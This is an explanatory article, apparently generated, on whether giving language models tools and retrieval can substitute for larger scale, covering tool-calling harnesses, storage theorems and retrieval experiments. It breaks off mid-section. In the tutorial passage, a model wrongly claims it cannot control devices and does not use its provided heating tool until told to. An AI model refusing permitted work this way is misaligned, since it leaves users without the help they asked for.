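# Can tool use substitute for scale as a route to AI capability?

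## What is the argument that tools can replace scale?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. Developers have made these models more capable mainly by making them larger and training them on more text, at steeply rising cost. They can also connect a model to ordinary software, such as a calculator, database, search engine or program that runs code. Some researchers argue that this can substitute for making the model larger, because the software is the product of decades of engineering that the model would otherwise have to relearn from text. If they are right, a modest model with good tools could do work that otherwise requires a model many times its size, and forecasts that tie AI's abilities to larger training runs would need revising.

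### What scale is and why it helps

Scale is the size of a model and its training, and three quantities measure it. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and they hold everything the model has learned. Training data is the text the model learns from, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. For a dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter on every token, a good approximation is

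training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Training the version with 70 billion parameters therefore took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would need a hundred times the compute, or two orders of magnitude more.

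During training, a model predicts the next token of a text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. Models with more parameters are generally better at this and at most other things. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, offers two explanations. The first is that the parameters amount to a compressed copy of the training text, so larger models can recall far more facts. The second is that larger models learn more abstract concepts. Goedecke cites interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model also had patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" or "pet". A search engine can supply facts that a small model lacks, but it is much less clear that any program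 can supply the missing abstractions.

Training methods have also improved. GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and scored about 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Goedecke compares it with a Gemma model from Google that is 58 times smaller and scores about 65%. Neither score involved tools. Part of the improvement comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the probabilities a large model assigns to every possible next token. This gives the small model much more information than the single token that happened to come next. Comparing an old large model with a new small one that has tools therefore measures the effect of several years of better training along with the effect of the tools.

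### How a tool call works

A tool is a program outside the model that the model can call and whose output it reads. Since a language model does nothing except turn text into text, the call has to be text as well: a request in a fixed format, which some other program must notice and act on. That other program is the harness, or scaffold, the software around a model that runs its tool calls, manages its context (the text in front of the model as it writes) and decides when it stops. A harness can be very simple. The one in Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a programming tutorial, takes fewer than 350 lines of code, and its first example goes like this:

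1. The harness puts a description of a tool into the context. The tool's name is `read_temperature`, its purpose is to return a room's temperature in degrees Celsius, and it needs one argument, the name of the room. After the description comes the user's request to find out the current temperature.
2. The model writes a call in place of an answer. It consists of the tool's name and the argument "living room".
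3. Generation pauses. The harness recognises the format, runs the program and gets back the value 25.
4. The harness adds both the call and the value to the context, then runs the model again on the longer text.
5. Generation resumes, and the model writes that the current temperature is 25°C. If the task had needed another tool, the model would have written another call here and the loop would have gone round again.

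The user in the example never mentioned a living room. The model made that up, and on some other runs it asked which room the user meant. There was also no thermometer. The tutorial's program returns 25 every time. The model has access only to a tool's description and the text it returns, not to how the tool works. A wrong call or a faulty tool can therefore make the answer wrong, and the final sentence will read just as smoothly.

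The tool call put something into the answer that is not stored in the model's parameters. Knowledge or skill is in-weight if it is stored in the parameters and in-tool if the model obtains it by calling a tool. Tool use is usually called retrieval when the tool fetches text from an external store and places it in the context.

Developers train models to call tools in general, not just particular ones, so new tools are easy to add. Someone writes the program and a few lines of description, and the model works from the description much as a programmer works from documentation. This does not always work. The tutorial used Mistral Small, a model with roughly 20 billion parameters. The author gave it a second tool for turning on the heating and asked it to do so if the room was under 40°C. The model read the temperature, then replied that it could not control physical devices. It turned on the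 heating only after the author explicitly told it to use the right tool. Educated Guesswork concludes that a smarter model and a larger set of tools are separate ways to improve the system, and that each makes the other more useful.

### The argument, step by step

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the case for tools over scale runs as follows.

1. Much of a large model's capacity goes on storing facts and on imitating procedures such as arithmetic.
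2. Ordinary software already supplies those facts and procedures, exactly and cheaply.
3. Learning to call software costs less than learning to imitate it.
4. So a small model with tools can match a large one.

The best-known advocate of the claim about capacity is Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years and was Patel's guest in October 2025. Karpathy said that training text from the internet is mostly junk, such as stock tickers, and that developers need very large models just to compress it all. He called most of that compression "memory work instead of cognitive work". Language models are very good at memorising. Karpathy's example is that a model can sometimes reproduce a random string of characters after training on it once or twice, which no person could do.

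Being good at memorising does not make a model accurate, though. Patel calculated that spreading Llama 3's 70 billion parameters over its 15 trillion training tokens leaves about 0.07 bits of room in the weights for each token. A token in the context takes up about 320 kilobytes of the model's temporary memory while it runs, some 35 million times as much. These figures measure room and do not show how much of it holds anything useful. Still, they fit what Karpathy describes from experience, which is that a model asked about a book from its training gives a roughly correct account, a "hazy recollection", and does much better with the relevant chapter in its context. Tool results also enter the context, so they get the larger amount of room per token.

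The least controversial part of the argument is that software supplies facts and procedures more exactly than a model does. Goedecke reckons that getting a short summary from a search engine is several orders of magnitude quicker and cheaper than running a model large enough to know the facts already. The fullest early statement of the argument, *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), came from the Israeli company AI21 Labs and listed what language models lacked. GPT-3 and the company's own model, Jurassic-1, could add two-digit numbers but gave confident, nonsensical answers for four-digit ones. Karpas and colleagues wrote that better training would help but would never make a model as robust as a 1970s pocket calculator. Their list also includes the current exchange rate and the client roster in a company's private database. However many parameters a model has, it cannot store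 what happened after its training or what its developers never had, so a tool that fetches such information is not replacing scale. Arguments for tools often rely on these examples, which show that tools are useful but not that they can substitute for a larger model.

Karpas and colleagues tested how much training a model needs to learn to call a tool. In their design, MRKL, a neural network called a router reads each request and sends it to a suitable module, which may be a language model or a conventional program. Calling a calculator means extracting the right numbers and operation from a sentence, so they trained a model of 7 billion parameters to do that. They left its parameters frozen and adjusted only ten artificial tokens at the front of its input, over 3,000 training steps. The training problems contained only single-digit numbers, while the test problems went up to nine digits.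 For comparison, they used the results in OpenAI's paper for GPT-3, which is 25 times the size and had no calculator.

| Digits in each number | 7-billion-parameter model with calculator, correct sums | GPT-3 without calculator, correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 9.3% |

The small model scored 100% on addition up to nine digits, and its multiplication accuracy dropped only once, to 98% at six digits. A bigger model can't improve on a perfect score, so the calculator fully replaced scale for sums in this format.

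The experiment's other results were weaker but more useful for judging the general argument. The calculator does not make mistakes, so every error came from the model passing it the wrong numbers or the wrong operation. After training on numbers written as digits, the model got only 15.6% of problems right when the numbers were written as words. When trained only on addition, it did well on subtraction and multiplication but got only 47.7% of division problems right. Separately, one phrasing that was not a question lowered division accuracy to about 73%, with wide variation between runs. More varied training data fixed most of these problems, and Karpas and colleagues concluded that the extra effort is often manageable. Teaching models to use tools has since become easier. In 2023, Meta's Toolformer learned where to place calls largely from examples it generated itself, and a present-day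 model needs only a description of the tool, as the thermometer example shows. Later models have also become much better at arithmetic without tools, so GPT-3's scores no longer measure what a large model lacks.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on a fourth, which is unstated. A model that leaves facts and procedures to tools must still understand the request, break it into parts, choose a tool, and notice when a result looks wrong. The argument assumes that a small model can do all this without the knowledge that surrounded these skills in training. Goedecke doubts that it can. People learn techniques of reasoning from particular cases and generalise only after much practice. If models are similar, a model that has lost the cases may lose the technique too. Or reasoning may depend on broad abstractions that seem to appear only in larger models. A better calculator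 or search engine would not help with either problem. Most of the disagreement about tools and scale is over this unstated premise, and much less of it is over whether calculators are better than neural networks at arithmetic.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who say that tools can replace scale may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The strongest claim is that tools replace scale. On this view, a small model with tools does as well as a large model with the same tools over a wide range of tasks, so there is little reason to build models beyond some modest size. A more moderate claim is that tools lower the scale needed. Larger models still do better, but tools let a smaller model reach a given level of performance. One measure of this effect is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to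 match the improvement from tools on a given test. If a model needs 10²⁵ operations of training to reach some score without tools, and a model with tools needs 10²⁴, the gain is tenfold. The last claim is that tools complement scale. If larger models gain as much from tools as small models do, or more, then tools are a reason to keep scaling.

Let S(N) be the score of a model of scale N working alone, and T(N) its score with tools. If tools replace scale, T(N) is nearly flat once N passes some small value. If tools only lower the scale required, T(N) keeps rising but reaches the target score at a smaller N than S(N) does. If tools and scale are complements, the difference T(N) − S(N) holds steady or widens as N grows.

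The last two can both be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model scores 40 alone and 70 with tools, while a large one scores 60 alone and 95 with tools. A company could truthfully announce that a small model with tools had beaten a large model, 70 to 60. Yet tools added 35 points to the large model's score and 30 to the small one's, and anyone who wanted the best result would still pay for the large one. If the large model instead scored 72 with tools, the small model with tools could nearly replace it, and the company could make the same announcement. The most readily reported comparison, between a small model with tools and a large one without them, can't distinguish the two situations.

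A useful experiment therefore tests small and large models both with and without tools, ideally using several sizes from one family so that the models differ only in scale. The test also needs to be hard enough that the large model has room to improve. A model that scores 90% without tools can gain at most 10 points, so if it gains less than a small model, the difference may reflect the test more than the tool. The experiment also needs to cover a range of tasks, because it is easy to show that a calculator replaces scale on arithmetic, but that result is little evidence about writing a legal brief or debugging a program.

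Tools might let people use smaller models every day without reducing the need for the largest training runs. A small model distilled from a large one is cheap to run, but someone had to train the large one first.

### Who has made the case

The idea is older than the language models it now concerns. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argued for picturing advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, image recognition and design, rather than as a single mind. On this account, broadly capable services work by coordinating narrower ones, and general intelligence belongs to the whole system, so no one component needs it. Drexler also held that neural networks and conventional symbolic software complement each other, and that providing a capability from outside can limit what a system develops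 inside.

Drexler's purpose was safety, not saving parameters, because an AI system without certain knowledge or skills is easier to bound. Drexler also didn't think small models would be enough for every service. The report says translation benefits from enormous breadth, since knowledge of psychology, history and even geophysics could improve the result. The report came out a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, and Drexler has acknowledged that later developments went partly against it. Drexler had expected specialised systems for specialised services, but a single general model turned out to be able to translate, summarise and write code.

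Drexler's more recent essays come closer to the claim about size. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* predicts advances that will "break the link between model size and knowledge scope" by moving knowledge out of the parameters and into explicit stores that people can update. In *Large Knowledge Models*, the store would also refine what it holds, by filtering out noise and checking sources against one another, and would serve a language model as long-term memory. This technology is still a proposal, and no system yet exists that would show how far the model could shrink.

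After GPT-3 appeared, a reader of Drexler asked online about the prospects for a similar model that could query a calculator instead of working out addition from scratch. The reader had the impression that prototype self-driving cars already relied on specialised vision and control systems and made little use of general-purpose learning. The reader also raised a worry based on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computation tend to beat clever specialised systems.

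Karpas and colleagues gave that question a moderate engineering answer. They objected to using a large language model for everything, but they called such models an essential backbone of any future AI system. In MRKL, a request that fits no specialised module goes to a huge general-purpose model, so it is a mistake to cite MRKL for the view that large models are unnecessary. They took no firm position on which kinds of computation belong inside the network and which outside, and they expected the boundary to move.

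Stephen Wolfram, whose company has spent some 40 years building software for exact computation, began making a related case weeks after ChatGPT's launch. In a January 2023 post, he proposed connecting ChatGPT to the company's question-answering system, Wolfram|Alpha. He made the case more emphatically in February 2026 in *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*, writing that language models are broad and in many ways human-like, but are not precise and cannot do deep computation, so every foundation model needs a "foundation tool". His proposed method computes new results while the model is generating and feeds them into its text, whereas ordinary retrieval can only fetch existing documents.

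The post announces the product it argues for, so the word "cannot" should be read with some caution. A model can also get exact results by writing its own program and running it in a free interpreter, so the need for precision does not by itself establish a need for Wolfram's software. On scale, Wolfram claims only that powerful models become more powerful with the tool, which makes it a complement to scale rather than a substitute. The post also suggests, more boldly, that most of the future growth in the models' practical value will come from how people harness and connect them.

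In *Position*, a Microsoft position paper, Singh, Bastos and Mulang narrow the model's role much further. They consider routine company work, which is mostly structured, rule-bound and dependent on particular records. For this work, they would use a language model as an interface that extracts structured information from text, and leave storage to knowledge bases and calculation to symbolic procedures. They object to distilled small models as well as large ones because both are meant to hold everything internally. They argue on theoretical grounds that a model of finite capacity cannot capture the full breadth of knowledge a business needs. That is a good reason to keep the records in a database. But outside deterministic workflows, the hard part is often reading an ambiguous email correctly and deciding which record it concerns, and the argument does not establish how large a model must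 be to do that.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has twice described the kind of small model this argument leads to. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), he answers a question about customising models by describing a "platonic ideal": a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context, holding every conversation, book and email of a person's life, whose weights never change. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) quotes him at a Snowflake conference on 2 June 2025 imagining a tiny model with superhuman reasoning, great speed and access to every conceivable tool, including physics simulators. Altman said it would not matter whether such a model contained the knowledge itself, and called using models as databases "sort of ridiculous" because they make slow, expensive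 and very broken ones.

This is about as strong as the replacement claim could be, but Altman offered it as an ideal, not a forecast. He said on one occasion that OpenAI could not get there yet, and on the other that it was not about to ship such a thing. Asked at the Sequoia event where value would come from, he named more infrastructure and smarter models alongside the scaffolding that integrates them into society. It is also not clear that the ideal would need fewer computing resources. At the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel gives for Llama 3, a trillion tokens of context would occupy 320 petabytes. A tiny model would need less per token, and engineers would surely find ways to reduce the total, but some of the scale removed from the parameters would reappear in the context.

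Karpathy told Patel that training on internet text fills the network with knowledge and, separately, builds the circuits that make it intelligent. The knowledge may even do harm, by making models rely on what they have memorised when a problem is new. Karpathy wants research to remove most of it and keep the "cognitive core", a model that retains strategies for thinking and solving problems but looks up facts. Karpathy guessed that a very good one could have a billion parameters, when the leading models had around a trillion. It would hold productive, rather human conversations, and would detect when it lacked the answer to a factual question and search for it.

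Karpathy was guessing about 20 years ahead, based on intuition about the field, not experiments. Patel thought the guess was too large. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, already outperformed the original GPT-4, which Patel put at more than a trillion, and if that trend continued, the core might shrink to tens of millions. Karpathy would not go far below a billion, because he thought a model needs a basic curriculum of knowledge in its weights. A model that has to look everything up, he argued, cannot think in its head. The cognitive core would therefore lack esoteric knowledge but keep a good deal of ordinary knowledge, and nobody has established how much of it a model needs in order to reason.

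Karpathy also did not expect anyone to reach the core without first building large models. In a July 2024 post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Karpathy wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data, and that models must get larger before they can get smaller because only large models can rewrite the data into a better form. He told Patel much the same a year later, saying that people would need intelligent models to cut the training set down to its cognitive parts, and would then probably distil the small model from a much better one.

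## Can looking facts up replace storing them in the model?

Karpathy's cognitive core would look up most facts instead of remembering them. How much smaller this would make a model depends on how many parameters the facts occupy and how well a small model uses facts it has just read. Researchers can work out a good deal about the first mathematically, but they need experiments to measure the second.

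### Why stored facts take up parameters

A model that has learned the rule for addition does not need to remember every sum, but there is no rule from which it can derive arbitrary facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese university's hacking contest, whose 2014 start date nobody could work out from general knowledge. A model might narrow a founding year to between 1500 and 2025, but picking one of those roughly 500 years still takes about 9 bits. To know the year without looking it up, the model must store those bits in its parameters.

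Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, but a trained parameter holds far fewer bits of factual knowledge. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts and estimated that a parameter holds about 2 bits of knowledge. John Morris and colleagues later estimated 3.6 bits.

### A theorem about storage

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved a lower limit on the size of a model that stores facts. In their setting a fact has three parts: a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne", "birthplace" and "Germany". A dataset gives one value for every pair of name and attribute. Suppose that models with P parameters of b bits each can learn every possible dataset of this kind, with perfect recall and no tools. Then

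P ≥ (number of names / b) × the sum, over the attributes, of log₂(number of possible values).

The proof only requires counting.

1. There are at most 2^(bP) ways to set P parameters of b bits each, so there are at most 2^(bP) different models.
2. Multiplying together the number of possible values of each attribute gives the number of ways to describe one person. Raising that product to the power of the number of names gives the number of possible datasets.
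3. Any two datasets disagree about at least one fact, so no model can be right about both. There must be at least as many models as datasets.
4. Taking the base-2 logarithm of both numbers gives the inequality.

The limit does not depend on how neural networks work, so it also applies to a hard disk with bP bits. In practice, models seem to store only 2 bits per parameter, so setting b to 2 gives a more realistic figure than using the full 16.

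Houliston and colleagues ran experiments on invented biographies, in which each person has a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), a current address (213) and an occupation (100). The base-2 logarithms of these counts are 2.81, 14.04, 7.73 and 6.64, which add up to about 31.2 bits per person. A billion people therefore need 31.2 billion bits, or about 15.6 billion parameters if each holds 2 bits of information. A database could hold the same values in 3.9 GB, plus some room for the names, while the parameters would take up 31 GB if stored at 16 bits each. The added computation matters more than the disk space, because a dense model would use these 15.6 billion parameters in training on every sentence, including those unrelated to anyone's birthplace.

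For comparison, Houliston and colleagues described a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that answers the same questions through a database. It needs at most 8 blocks, or layers. Its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people or possible values. It works as follows:

1. Some parts of the network respond to the fixed words around the name, such as "Where was … born?", and record that the question concerns a birthplace.
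2. The network writes the start of the matching database query.
3. It copies the name from the question into the query.
4. The database returns a value, and the network copies it into the answer.

The network doesn't need to store any facts about the person. The same parameters work with any database, whereas a model that stores facts in its parameters needs different ones for each new dataset. The information still has to be stored somewhere, but storage is cheaper in a database. This second result shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training would find one.

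### Training models to memorise or to look up

Houliston and colleagues tested this by training small two-layer transformers, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, from scratch on the biographies. Some models had to answer from memory, while others first had to write a database query. For each number of facts, the researchers looked for the smallest model that recalled at least 95% of them.

Answering from memory took about 8.14 extra parameters per fact. Since a fact in this data carries 7.8 bits on average, these models stored slightly less than 1 bit per parameter, half the usual estimate. With a database, the required size also grew at first, but it levelled off at around 1,000 facts. A test with unfamiliar databases showed why. Models that had trained on only a few facts did worse on new people than a program that always gives the same answer, because they had memorised the answers despite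 having a database to consult. Models that had trained on more than about 1,000 facts had learned to write queries, so they could use a database they had never seen. Giving a model a tool during training therefore does not stop it from memorising unless memorising is harder than looking things up.

The team's results with existing models have more practical value, because few people will train a language model from scratch to answer questions about four attributes. The team taught between 500 and 50,000 of the invented facts to released models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage, as a rough check on general language ability. Memorising facts lowered scores, especially for small models and large numbers of facts, and even the larger models declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Learning to query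 the database left scores almost unchanged and took fewer than 20 training steps, regardless of how many facts the database held.

Adding facts to a finished model is still possible. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) wrote real facts into released Qwen3 and Gemma models, which could then answer, without retrieval, 78–88% of the questions about obscure subjects that they had previously got wrong. But this had a similar drawback, as HellaSwag accuracy fell by 13.7 points over six successive updates, with most of the loss coming from the first.

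### What larger models remember

Real facts differ from the invented ones in that some appear in the training data far more often than others. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They then checked whether each work existed, whether the details were right and whether it was relevant. For 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the quality of the references roughly followed

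quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation. It implies that making a model ten times larger helps as much as choosing a topic with about 1,600 times as much literature.

At the bottom of the curve, models mostly fill in templates. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model whose size Smith and colleagues knew, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. They estimate that a model would need around 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the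 rural topic. The coefficients above give about 33 trillion, so the estimate is only good to an order of magnitude. A library catalogue can list those 32 works immediately, so there seems to be little reason to build a model of either size to do it.

Better training does not seem to help much with obscure facts. Li tested open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 models, size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer models scored no better than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. Small models have caught up with older large ones on exams such as MMLU, but not on facts they can only memorise.

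Li also found that in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, recall depends more on the total number of parameters than on the number in use. Such a model can hold many facts without a matching increase in computation. Moving the facts to a database would therefore save a lot of memory, but less computation than the dense-model example suggests.

A model may fail to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original context, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. Two of those questions ran in reverse, so a model that could say where Oasis played its first gig also had to name the band that played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini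 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer immediately. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not produce directly.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that future improvements in factual accuracy may rely less on scale. That need not conflict with Li's results, because Wikipedia is a standard source of training text, while Li's hardest questions concern obscure facts such as the research field of a computer scientist with a few dozen citations. The finding adds to the case for looking facts up, because a search can help with facts that the model stored but cannot recall, as well as those it never stored.

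### A larger store or a larger model

Researchers have tried replacing some of a model's parameters with stored text since at least 2022, when two systems, RETRO and Atlas, built retrieval into the training of language models. *Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that fairly small models with very large text stores could outperform much larger models without them. Many later systems attach a separate search system to a finished model, which lets developers enlarge the store without retraining anything.

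*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) tested this with Pythia, a family of open research models. With a datastore of 100 billion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model matched the 12-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions, and with a larger datastore it scored higher. The 12-billion-parameter model had no datastore, so the result cannot show whether retrieval replaces scale or complements it.

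Ning and colleagues tested five Qwen3 models, always with a store of between 22 million and 264 million web pages, and measured how often the models' answers to Natural Questions items exactly matched an accepted answer.

| Web pages in the store | 0.6B parameters | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 16.7% | 23.7% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 32.5% |
| 44 million | 19.5% | 28.3% | 32.3% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
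| 264 million | 25.1% | 31.3% | 34.9% | 35.8% | 37.7% |

With double the original store, the 4-billion-parameter model outscored the 8-billion-parameter model using the original store. When both had the same store, the larger model always scored higher. The gap between the smallest and largest models narrowed from 15.8 points to 12.6 as the store grew twelvefold. Most of the improvement came by the time the store reached five or six times its original size. On this test, a larger store reduced the model size needed for a given score but didn't remove the advantage of a larger model.

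The larger stores helped because the retrieved passages contained the answer more often. When the passages did contain it, the models used them successfully about as often as before. Searching took only about 7 million operations per question, compared with 1.7 trillion for even the smallest model to read the passages and write an answer.

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained their own models, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, so that they could control what each one had read. They measured loss, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the correct answer, and fitted it with

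loss with retrieval = loss without retrieval − C × N^(−δ) × (D/N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR).

N is the number of parameters in billions, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the store. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each of nine tests. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more from retrieval, and if ζ is positive, so do models with less training per parameter. Both were positive on seven of the nine tests. A store with only one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain observed.

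By this measure, retrieval looks like a substitute for scale, but larger and better-trained models gained more from it in multiple-choice accuracy. Retrieved text made the right answer more probable for small models, but less reliably made it the most probable choice. Singh and colleagues therefore call retrieval a complement to learning in the parameters, and "not a uniform substitute for pretraining".

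They also tried stores containing only text that the models had already trained on. For models of 728 million to 3 billion parameters, this gave 72–92% of the benefit of new text. Most of the benefit of retrieval in these tests therefore came from showing the model text it had already seen, which fits the evidence from Calderon and colleagues that models cannot always recall what they have stored.

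The choice of measure also matters in *NanoKnow* (2026). Supplying a passage that contained the answer multiplied accuracy on Natural Questions by 2.4 in the smallest model and by 1.9 in the largest. But the smallest model started from a lower score, so its larger multiple does not necessarily mean it gained more correct answers.

### Factual tests with and without search

Search can nearly eliminate the need for memory on short questions whose answers are easy to find. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) presents a set of hard factual questions for testing what models know unaided, and recommends using them only for that purpose because models with tools get almost everything right.

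*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 commercial models, which newer ones have since overtaken. Their scores from memory ranged from 15.8% to 76.4%. With a search engine, on a different set of questions, their scores ranged only from 60.0% to 83.8%. GPT-5 mini scored far below Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory (16.0% against 63.2%) but above it with search (67.9% against 63.9%). Gemini 3 Pro came first on both tests.

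These results exaggerate how much search narrows the gap between small and large models. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 68% of the memory questions, so its score reflects a tendency not to guess as well as a lack of knowledge. The search test also excludes every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer unaided, which leaves fewer questions where knowledge stored in the model would help. And because the two tests use different questions, subtracting one score from the other does not give the gain from search.

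*Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the experiment needed to answer the question. Developers usually teach a model to search after its main training. Ponkshe and colleagues instead inserted search queries and their results into the main training text, then tested models of three sizes on the same eight sets of questions, with and without search.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Average without search | Average with search | Gain in points |
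|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 8.8% | 24.8% | 16.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 13.5% | 30.3% | 16.8 |
| 3.3 billion | 2.35 × 10²¹ | 14.6% | 32.0% | 17.4 |

The smallest model with search scored slightly higher than SmolLM3-3B without it (24.8% against 23.6%), although SmolLM3-3B was trained with about 6,700 times as much compute. Search could therefore save a developer limited to a small model a lot of training compute. But the gain from search, T(N) − S(N), held steady or widened slightly as the models grew, which is the pattern expected when tools complement scale. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because models trained this way remember less than ordinary models of the same size and so score lower without search.

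Larger released models sometimes gain more from search too. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models had similar accuracy from memory, but search added 27.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 42.1 for gpt-oss-120b. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) found the opposite pattern on 250 questions about nuclear fusion. Access to the literature raised Gemma 4's score from 34.7 to about 49, but GPT-5.4's only from 63.2 to about 64, probably because GPT-5.4 had already stored most of the useful facts. Gemma 4 with the literature still scored about 14 points below GPT-5.4 without it, so missing facts explain only about half of the original difference.

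### What the theorem leaves out

A later version of Houliston and colleagues' work is titled *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*. This claim is true in the setting they analysed, but that setting omits much of what makes search difficult.

A model that looks facts up depends on the database being correct. Real search results may be out of date, irrelevant or false, and the model inherits their errors. When Ponkshe and colleagues altered retrieved passages to support wrong answers, models trained to search followed the false evidence more readily than ordinary models did. *Retrieved but Not Read* found that when open models answered questions about sports from the short snippets on a results page, 20% of the answers were out of date. When they cited a page they had opened, only 1 answer in 48 was out of date. Search can even make a model less accurate overall. *SealQA*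 (2025) uses questions for which search results tend to be unhelpful or contradictory. On the questions whose answers never change, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 20.3% without search to 12.7% with it.

The theorem also assumes well-formed questions, which follow fixed templates and use names that exactly match entries in the database. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes one of the closest real equivalents, a set of models that learn during training to look facts up in a database of 54.6 million entries, each linking a thing, a relationship and a value. When Ponkshe and colleagues tested one of these models, it scored 25.6% on PopQA, whose questions come from entries of much the same form, but only 5.1% on Natural Questions, whose questions were typed into Google by people.

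To benefit from an ordinary search engine, a model has to search when it needs to and use the right search terms. Skill at this varies even among models of similar size. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that search raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on French trivia questions from 47% to 79%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 51% to 63%. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), GPT-5 mini reached 83% on questions outside its own knowledge when it could search, while Mistral Small gained little or nothing because it rarely searched.

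Real retrieval also gets harder as the database grows, unlike the perfect lookup in the theorem. *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* (2025) found that dense retrieval, a common method that matches a question to passages by numerical similarity, became less accurate as the collection grew. A larger store is more likely to contain the answer, as Ning and colleagues found, but it also contains more passages that only resemble the answer.

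The lower limit also overstates how many parameters a model needs to memorise real facts, because it applies to models that must be able to learn any possible dataset, including ones whose facts are unrelated. Real facts are often related. Houliston and colleagues varied how closely the facts were related by making members of the same family more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation. The more the facts overlapped, the fewer parameters the models needed to memorise them. The limit still grows in proportion to the number of independent facts, but a billion real biographies would contain fewer of those than the 15.6-billion-parameter calculation assumes.

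Finally, the theorem covers recalling one fact at a time. The 400-million-parameter model that did well with search beat SmolLM3-3B on three of four tests of single facts, but scored lower on all four tests that required combining facts. Most of those differences were within the margin of error. The clearest was on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the small model scored 20.3% with search and 25.2% without it, so the search results seem to have lowered its score.

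Questions like these name what the model should look up. For example, one search question from Cheng and colleagues asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, which a model can plan as a few searches and an addition. Looking facts up is harder when nothing in the question points to the missing fact. A doctor who knows that a drug can cause a rash may make the connection on seeing the patient. A model that has to look up side effects in a database must first recognize, without using the database, that the drug may be relevant.

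## Can running code replace skills learned in training?

Language models learn long multiplication badly, even though the method fits on a page and works for any two numbers. Unlike a long list of birth dates, it should take very few parameters to store. The reasons models learn it badly matter for deciding whether a larger model would do better or whether a program should do the multiplication.

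### Why models learn multiplication badly

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before it writes the next digit. Some digits of a product take much more computation than others. Multiplying two 4-digit numbers involves 16 products of single digits. The last digit of the answer depends on only one of them, while the fourth digit from the right depends on ten, because of the carries.

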